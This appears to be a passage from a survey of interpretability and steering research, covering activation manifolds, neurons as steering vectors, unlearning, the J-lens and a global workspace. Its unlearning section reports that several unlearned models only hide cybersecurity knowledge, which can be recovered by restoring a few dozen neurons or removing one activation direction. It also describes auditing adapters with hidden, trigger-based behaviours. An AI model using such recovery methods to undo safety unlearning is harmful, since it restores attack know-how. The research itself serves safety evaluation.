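Steering along the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average. As steering moved from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

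Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 chosen components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how much each method overwrote rather than from the shape of the path.

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. The optimiser started from a straight line within the first 32 components, and the path it found bent towards the activation manifold. On a measure of fit where 1 is a perfect match, the optimised paths scored 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

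But a path gets a better deviation score for passing through the days in between, which is not always the goal. Both methods target the same average activation, so someone who only wants the model to say "Thursday" can steer straight to it. Following the curve matters more for steering at intermediate strengths or changing a quantity by a controlled amount.

The same approach worked for surfaces. When Llama read a long random walk over words assigned to a 5 × 5 grid, its activations formed a curved sheet, and the researchers could steer the vertical position without changing the horizontal one. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line blurred it.

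Measurements in these tasks consistently found better paths for steering. The broader claim that steering is a problem of "finding the right geometry" is a working hypothesis. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they say it is unclear how such concepts should be described.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

For some quantities, intermediate points have a clear meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of integers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's mean and spread. As the mean varied, the model's activations traced a curve, which the researchers call a belief manifold.

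Steering in a straight line from one mean to another shifted the predicted mean but also widened the predicted spread. Steering along the curve shifted the mean and left the spread nearly unchanged, at least over part of the range. Preserving the spread is a clearer practical benefit than a tidy path through the weekdays, because the spread was supposed to stay the same.

Varying both the mean and the spread gives a sheet of activations. If the network combined the two by addition, adding the displacement for the mean to the displacement for the spread would reproduce the sheet. Sarfati and colleagues found that it doesn't, so the two quantities interact.

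An independent researcher later reproduced both the steering results and the failure of addition. Even with the original code, however, the researcher could not match the published accuracy for interpolating between probes for neighbouring means. The steering result has therefore been replicated, but only for one small model and a numerical task.

### What lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the network uses the parts of the curve between the seven averages, which the curve's smoothness alone doesn't show. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

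Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They found the same shifts for clock times, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction off the circle, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

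Uncertainty between two days doesn't move activations into the gaps between spokes either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved activations towards the centre, along the spoke for one of the two days. When the prompt favoured neither day, activations were on average 21 to 27% closer to the centre, but no further from the nearest spoke.

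Steering gave different results at different layers. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2, the output changed little near each day's position on the circle and quickly in between. The change was smoother in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a mixture of two days almost directly produces a mixture of their probabilities. A smooth response there is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers treat the circle as continuous.

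The overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was also smallest at the seven days. Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is typical of real inputs, but acknowledge that this link needs more work. Ordinary web text provides stronger evidence. Context shifted all seven days together, and after the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

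Several groups have measured the circular arrangement in several models. The continuous ring is a provisional model that fits the late layers fairly well and the early layers badly. Weekdays are a hard case for this model because there are only seven, and the result may not carry over to quantities such as a mean.

### Whether the network uses the circle

Small transformers trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, compute with circles. A language model could likewise work out "three days after Friday" by rotating Friday's position on a circle of weekdays.

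Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at least read the day from the circle. They put a different day's position into the circular plane and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. But a network that only looked up the day from its position would respond the same way. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

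In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18. At that position, probes first detected a reliable circle for the answer in layers 22 to 25.

Their patching experiments support this account. When they copied the part of the activation that held the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, produced 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of such patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. Even when the model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", the patch often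 produced the right total, in this case 30. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

The addition itself uses different circles from those of the calendar. The model represents a sum by its position on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same position. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The model also uses these neurons for ordinary addition.

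So successful steering along the weekday circle doesn't show that the model uses the circle to compute the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, after the model had computed the answer and placed it on the circle. They note that all their experiments alter the output directly, and that it would be more interesting to control intermediate steps. For this problem, that would mean changing the sum in layer 18.

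### Finding a shape without knowing it first

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves by grouping activations by the correct answer, and for letters, ages and the grid they also supplied the order. Nobody has a comparable list of answers for a concept like deception.

Engels and colleagues found their circles with less help. A sparse autoencoder needs many dictionary entries to cover a circle, and these entries point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped similar entries. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored each group by how hard it was to split. The circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2. But a person still had to recognise them, and the search found few other interpretable shapes. The researchers don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

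Personas have no natural order. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models about 2,000 character descriptions, asked each character 40 questions, and averaged the activations. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two personas as the shortest route through these links, counting steps in unusual directions as longer.

The test was to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. Route distance was right 66 to 68% of the time, compared with 61 to 62% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. This is a modest result, since the less similar persona was always at least three times as far from the third in measured behaviour as the more similar one. A flat measure that only reweights directions reached 63 to 64%, so roughly two of the five or six percentage points gained over straight-line distance don't require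 curvature.

Curvature is hard to establish from this many points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions, and even a grid with only two points along each of 15 dimensions would need 32,768 personas. They checked that uneven sampling didn't explain the differences in curvature between types of persona, but at this density the shortest routes can only roughly approximate a surface. They also report that steering along these routes gives more coherent intermediate characters than steering along straight lines, mostly where the two paths differ most. They found that routes between neighbours predict behaviour better than straight lines do, but the curved surface of personas is still a working hypothesis.

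### A cylinder around each input

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a different geometric reason why steering is unreliable. Gao, Zhang and colleagues keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed, straight direction, but allow these directions to overlap. The cylinder describes the space around one input, not the shape of a concept.

Its axis is the difference between the input's activation and an activation that expresses the target concept fluently. This difference usually includes other concepts. Suppose the target concept always contributes (1, 1). For input A, the other concepts contribute (2, −1), so the axis is (3, 0). For input B, they contribute (1, 0), so the axis is (2, 1).

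We now add the steering vector (3, 1) to both. It leans 18 degrees from A's axis, towards the target concept, and 8 degrees from B's axis, away from the target. According to the hypothesis, leaning towards the target helps the concept appear, and leaning away delays or suppresses it. The same vector can therefore affect two inputs differently, and the input whose axis is closer to the vector may respond less well.

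A real activation space has many directions perpendicular to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise them with a "normal plane", which contains the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main perpendicular direction of the others. They use the term "sensitive sectors" for the parts of this plane that help the concept appear.

The paper also presents a theorem that nobody can reliably predict the sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector alone. The proof is right that many combinations of concepts give the same axis when there are more concepts than dimensions. But it then assumes that the other concepts' combined perpendicular push can be weaker or stronger than the target's. The paper's own equations require the two pushes to cancel exactly, as they do for A, where they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the example, anyone who knew the target's direction could work out the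 helpful side from the axis. The uncertainty comes from not knowing that direction, so the theorem does not show that steering is inherently unpredictable.

The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with a further check on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test, Gao and colleagues shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. Both the concept and garbled text then appeared only at higher steering strengths. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but so would almost any theory, because shrinking one part of the vector also shortens the whole vector.

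Another test compared inputs with similar axes. This similarity did not predict whether the concept appeared at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034). This result fits the idea of hidden sectors, but noisy measurements could also produce it.

The most direct evidence is a map of the space around individual inputs in Gemma. The researchers optimised vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target text, then used the three directions along which these vectors varied most to define the axis and plane of a cylinder. They measured how poorly the model predicted the target text (the loss) at points around and along the axis. The average loss varied by 0.51 with the angle around the axis, compared with 0.07 for a randomly placed cylinder, so the angle has a real effect. That effect is much smaller on average than the effect of distance along the axis, over which the loss varied by 6.05.

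Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework "rather than a directly verifiable property of model representations". Shafran and Geva found that a concept's best steering direction changes with context, which explains the same unreliability with fewer assumptions. Researchers can also compute that direction for a given input, which they cannot do for the sectors.

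## Neurons, features, heads and layers as places to intervene

An intervention has a location as well as a direction. The available locations depend on what counts as a component, meaning anything a researcher reads or changes as a unit. Neurons, attention heads and layers are part of the network's architecture, while the entries of a sparse autoencoder, usually called features, come from a second network.

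Changing any of these units changes something else too:

| Component | What one reads | What one changes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number, its activation | How much of its output vector enters the stream | Every other computation that uses the neuron |
| Autoencoder feature | One entry's strength | The activation along that entry's direction | Features whose directions overlap with it |
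| Attention head | Its attention weights and output | Its output at chosen positions | Everything else the head copies there |
| Layer | The whole residual-stream vector at a position | That whole vector | All the unrelated information in it |
| Token position | Any of the above at one point in the text | The same thing at that point | Later positions that attend to it |
| Weights | The network's constants | The constants themselves | Every input that depends on them |

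A feature's label is a poor guide to whether changing the feature will steer the model. A note published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers reversed its sign. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked related to blue, but the text that most activated one of them was not specifically about blue.

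Attention heads often work in groups. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) combines several GPT-2 Small heads that attend broadly regardless of the words into one linear summary of the surrounding text. The summary approximates the heads' joint effect on later neurons, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Silencing one of these heads would therefore remove only part of such a neuron's input.

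Researchers disagree on what a neuron is. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* classes about 5% of neurons as safety neurons, while *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* finds that they make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in self-attention layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also counts each coordinate of an attention block's output as a neuron. These coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no particular reason to be individually meaningful. From here on, "neuron" means an MLP neuron.

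### Neurons as context-gated steering vectors

Interpretability researchers had largely given up on reading single neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the reasons: one neuron can mix several meanings, lists of neurons had no stated threshold, and findings did not carry over between studies. But reading neurons directly requires no second model, and a researcher can remove a neuron to test what it does.

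In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, argued that earlier work had looked too much at what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. This is always a multiple of one fixed vector w, so they call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". In ordinary steering the researcher chooses the strength, whereas here the network computes it from the vector x that enters the MLP:

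h′ = h + a(x)w

In Llama and many other recent models, a(x) is a product of two terms:

a(x) = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), then x = (3, 2) gives a strength of 5.7, x = (3, −2) gives −5.7, and x = (−5, 2) gives only −0.07. The vector g mostly determines whether the neuron acts, and u determines whether it adds or subtracts w.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 helps produce the token "John" in answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Its output vector, w, explains its role only when the sign is reversed, because the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting w. Shone and Dunlap read such outputs with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector into words the model is disposed to produce.

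In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that for 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to remove 44 to 273 neurons to make the model forget. When they intervened on the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez.

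Changing a neuron can have unintended effects even when its meaning is clear. The "John" neuron has one output but is used for two unrelated facts, so silencing it should weaken both. Similarly, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap considerably, and that setting the shared neurons to the activations produced by helpfulness training made the models less safe.

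The interpretability company Goodfire independently reached a similar view of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these blocks' neuron activations to zero on every run raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations.

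Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence for neurons with arbitrary mixtures of meanings. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it has more support for strong activations than for everything neurons do. Anthropic's interpretability team is putting less effort into breaking networks down into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change partly to an urgent need for tools that help with present-day safety work.

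### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

Most steering methods use one vector both to detect a concept and to control it. A neuron has separate vectors, reading along g and u and writing along w. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for both detection and control in models with published weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the text that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. Neither method required labelled examples or further training.

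The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Probes, by contrast, detect well but steer poorly, possibly because later layers already receive these output vectors during normal operation, whereas a probe's training does not ensure that later layers use its direction.

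The website *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed strongly along w, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." But the pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector, so they could overwhelm the existing activation. The replies therefore show how later layers respond to an extreme input and give little indication of a neuron's normal role. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) instead measures single-neuron pushes against a "coherence budget".

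Neurons also helped to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. 凤凰网 describes a blind test on 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Ten were harmless controls, and 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as believing a planted falsehood. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

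| Auditor's tools | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs and steering along the largest fine-tuning changes | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

The last 14 points of the improvement came from the neuron readings, and the rest came from steering. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the verdicts, using a description of how each model had been trained, so errors shared by the auditor and the grader could have affected the scores.

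One of the adapters made a model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers usually check whether it worked by seeing if the model scores lower on relevant questions. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had put through unlearning using WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

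According to 凤凰网, the benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

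A ranking isn't conclusive, because the right answer may simply be the most natural-sounding one. Interventions inside the models provide better evidence. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. A few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold many separate facts, since removing just one fact usually took 44 or more. These neurons more likely kept the model from using facts stored elsewhere.

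Shone and Dunlap found two main ways the methods hid answers. The first resembles a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way.

The second blocks the answer near the output. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers and then disappear close to the end. These algorithms made a group of neurons, which fire on all kinds of text, 3 to 50 times more active, and TAR made some of them hundreds of times more active.

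With two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the activations in one common direction. Removing this direction raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Intervening on a single direction worked well here, probably because unlearning had shifted the activations in the same way across the whole subject.

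Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". That is a fair reading for the 14 models, but the other nine may have lost the knowledge or may hide it in a way this test misses. Deeb and Roger found similar signs in 2024 by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its original level.

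Someone with access to a model's weights may be able to recover much of its hidden knowledge by intervening on a few dozen neurons or one direction in its activations, even when prompting alone can't recover it.

### Where a function is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where a network seems to store a fact are not reliably the best places to edit the weights to change it. They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activation at one layer, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The tracing results gave almost no information about how well an edit would work at a given layer.

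The residual stream is additive, so the layer that tracing identifies need not be the best one to edit. If layer 5 normally adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", making layer 9 subtract 3 has the same direct effect on that logit as removing layer 5's contribution. Tracing would point to layer 5, even though layer 9 is an equally good place for the edit, or a better one if fewer other computations depend on it.

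Developers can choose where a network stores certain knowledge during training, so they don't have to search for it later. Anthropic has studied one method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of parameters, which developers can then remove, and another that puts it in modules they can switch on or off. *TULIP* (2026) keeps ordinary training and selects the layers for unlearning separately for each input.

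The same problem arises in steering. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tried to switch the output language of seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters by changing one layer at a time. At each layer, Srivastav took activations from thousands of translated sentence pairs, computed the 150 perpendicular directions along which they varied most, and chose the one that best separated the two languages as the language axis. Srivastav then moved activations along this axis by α times the average gap between the languages. For example, when steering from English to Chinese, α = 1 moves the average English activation to the Chinese average along the axis.

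The effective layers varied with the model family, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23 and was weak around layer 12. Steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. At layer 18 with α = 2, it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%.

Random vectors of the same length had little effect. Pushing along the language axis at layer 18 with α = 5, five times the normal gap, made 99.4% of the output Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the axis controls language, although such a large push probably takes the model well outside its usual states. Strong pushes in the last layers often produced repetitive text.

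Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it in every pair that included English. This might mean that steering towards a model's dominant language is easier, although the Chinese–Spanish results showed no consistent asymmetry. A layer that works for one switch therefore needs testing again for the reverse switch and for other languages and models.

Setting neuron activations is another way to change a model's output language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets the neurons for the source language to a neutral baseline and those for the target language to their usual average. These are two separate changes, which a single steering vector combines. The two sets of neurons can overlap, and shared neurons take the target-language value.

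### Replacing a state or adding a direction

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Picking the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only for the first sentence. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German to compare models' answers with what a linear probe can read from their activations.

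On questions of the "promised" kind, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model was right 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the best probe reached 90%. The gap remained with the 14-billion-parameter version, which was right 58% of the time when it had to choose the correct paraphrase, compared with 100% for the probe. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and combination of token positions, and the test set is small.

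Lu and colleagues then used activation patching to trace the gap to particular layers, though they call these results preliminary. In the chat models, the probe can read out the answer about ten layers before the unembedding matrix can.

Patching a whole state can succeed where adding a probe's direction fails. Replacing the activation h with another prompt's activation is the same as adding the difference between them, which can involve every coordinate and varies between pairs of prompts, whereas a probe supplies one fixed direction. Most of the probes in this study also take two or three token positions together as input, so their weights do not define a direction at any single position.

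Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5), and x and y are both 0 for "told" sentences and both 1 for "promised" sentences. A probe can classify the sentences perfectly from x alone. But adding 1 to x in a "told" sentence leaves the neuron's output at 0, while patching in the whole state, (1, 1), raises it to 0.5. The layer and position are a good place to intervene, but the probe's direction is only part of what needs to change. Steering with a single vector can still work, since adding (1, 1) here has the same effect as the patch. So a failed attempt to steer along one probe's direction is weak evidence against intervening at that layer.

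### Sparse internal control and its six tests

If location and direction both matter, one can search for them together. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) defines a candidate control node as a site, a direction to push in there, and a cost. The site specifies a layer, a component, a token position and a slice of the activation, so the definition covers most of the components in the first table. The aim is to find a small, low-cost set of nodes that brings the output close to a target while limiting the total push and leaving unrelated prompts nearly unchanged.

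There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 nodes from 1,000, too many to test, so Zhang estimates each node's effect by multiplying the Jacobian by the node's direction. One selection algorithm, Driver-OMP, repeatedly adds the node that best accounts for the remaining distance to the target. The other, Coverage-Driver, favours nodes that help with prompts the earlier choices didn't cover. Zhang then refits the intervention strengths. The last step tests the whole intervention in the real model, because the Jacobian is accurate only for small changes.

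Zhang proposes six tests for the result. Suppose a score starts at −2 and the target is 3:

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | How close the normal dose comes to the target | The score reaches 2, leaving 1/5 of the distance |
| Signed reversal | Whether the opposite push undoes the change | Starting from 3, the score falls to −1 |
| Dose response | How the effect varies with the dose | Half the dose gives about half the change |
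| Feedback controllability | Whether adjusting only the dose can reach other targets | Repeated corrections bring the score to 0 |
| Off-target preservation | How much unrelated prompts change | Their next-token probabilities barely move |
| Held-out reuse | Whether the sites or pushes work on new prompts | The same nodes work on unseen questions |

Several of the earlier failures would each show up on a different test. Walsh and Barkett's gambling direction fails signed reversal, because pushing in either direction slightly raised the average bet. Hewitt's vector reaches its targets but has no sensible dose response, because it switches the model to a different task at each of four strengths. The context-specific directions that Shafran and Geva computed do badly on held-out reuse.

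Zhang tried the approach on four tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence, multiple-choice questions, sentiment and refusal. These exploratory experiments suggest that small sets of nodes can steer such behaviours, but which tests an intervention passed depended on the task and on how much was known about the right direction. None of the six tests compares an intervention with random directions of the same size, so researchers would still need to add that control.

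## A shared workspace in the middle layers

A language model probably uses different components to look up France's capital, currency and language. If these components all read "France" from the same direction, earlier layers only need to write it once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that models have a shared format of this kind. They describe a small set of representations that a model can report, hold in mind on request and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

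The name comes from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and largely in isolation, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a small workspace that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues compare only what the two kinds of workspace do, and take no position on whether models have experiences. They point out that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a single pass through its layers. Their evidence for this working picture is a set of regularities they measured mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, and published the reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*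 (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the workspace by asking which words an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works in four steps:

1. For a layer ℓ and a token position, compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream, at that position and at every later one, with respect to the activation.
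2. Average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This gives one square matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation h by this matrix, then apply the model's usual rescaling and its unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token a score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

As a formula:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. This vector points in the direction that raises the token's score most on average across many contexts.

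A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general disposition to say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over contexts keeps only what they have in common. For example, if the gradient for "dog" is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another, the average is (1, 0). Averaging can also remove a direction that matters a great deal in a few contexts. Capacity, by contrast, describes how sensitive the output is in one context.

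The J-lens differs from two older lenses in its use of the Jacobian. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, which is equivalent to treating J_ℓ as the identity. This works in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to give the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. For one question with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars" and then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

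### J-space is not a subspace

J-space consists of the activations that a few J-lens vectors can build by addition. For a chosen number k, usually 25 or fewer, it contains every vector of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no a below zero

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors at that layer.

Suppose a two-dimensional space has three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. J-space is then three rays from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to it, but their sum, (1, 1), does not, and neither does (−1, 0). A linear subspace would have to contain both. The smallest subspace that contains all three rays is the whole plane. The same is true of a real model, which has more tokens than dimensions, so that its J-lens vectors typically span the entire residual stream. J-space is small only because of the limit on how many vectors one may combine and the ban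 on negative weights. (A formula in the paper's appendix uses linear spans, which would allow negative weights, but the text around it rules them out.)

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in J-space. In the example, the component of (2, 0.5) is (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). Checking every combination of 25 vectors from a real vocabulary is impossible, so the researchers approximate the nearest point with a search that adds vectors step by step.

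Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance at every layer they measured, after subtracting what an equal number of random directions would explain. Typically about 25 J-lens vectors were active at once.

The 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since the word "shark" may activate "whale", "fish" and "ocean" together. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 at any point, even counting every layer of the workspace. In a single layer, it was one or two. Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 was high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, and suggested the contents may be closer to a single "state of mind".

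### Swapping an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If those vectors were the first two axes, the swap would turn (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2). The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

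Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the corresponding new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might partly point towards "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds this convincing. But in a replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, he found some prompts on which the two swaps were about equally effective.

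A further experiment tested whether J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each intermediate concept and split it into its J-space component, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space components changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainders. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into J-space. In a similar test on naming a concept, 59% of swaps succeeded for the J-space component and 5% for the remainder.

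These are the paper's most useful results for control, because they show that a small, identifiable part of a vector produces most of its effect. They do not show that every concept has such a part. When the researchers swapped one concept for another across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Changing "France" to "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent, and 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked. None of the 48 swaps between numbers worked at normal strength. The model may do this arithmetic outside J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may poorly match the directions it uses.

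### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word in several layers was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence.

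It is less clear how much of this is control. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept had almost the same effect as mentioning it. Telling the model the concept was irrelevant did reduce the concept's presence, so the model can adjust what J-space holds, but the effect depends heavily on the wording.

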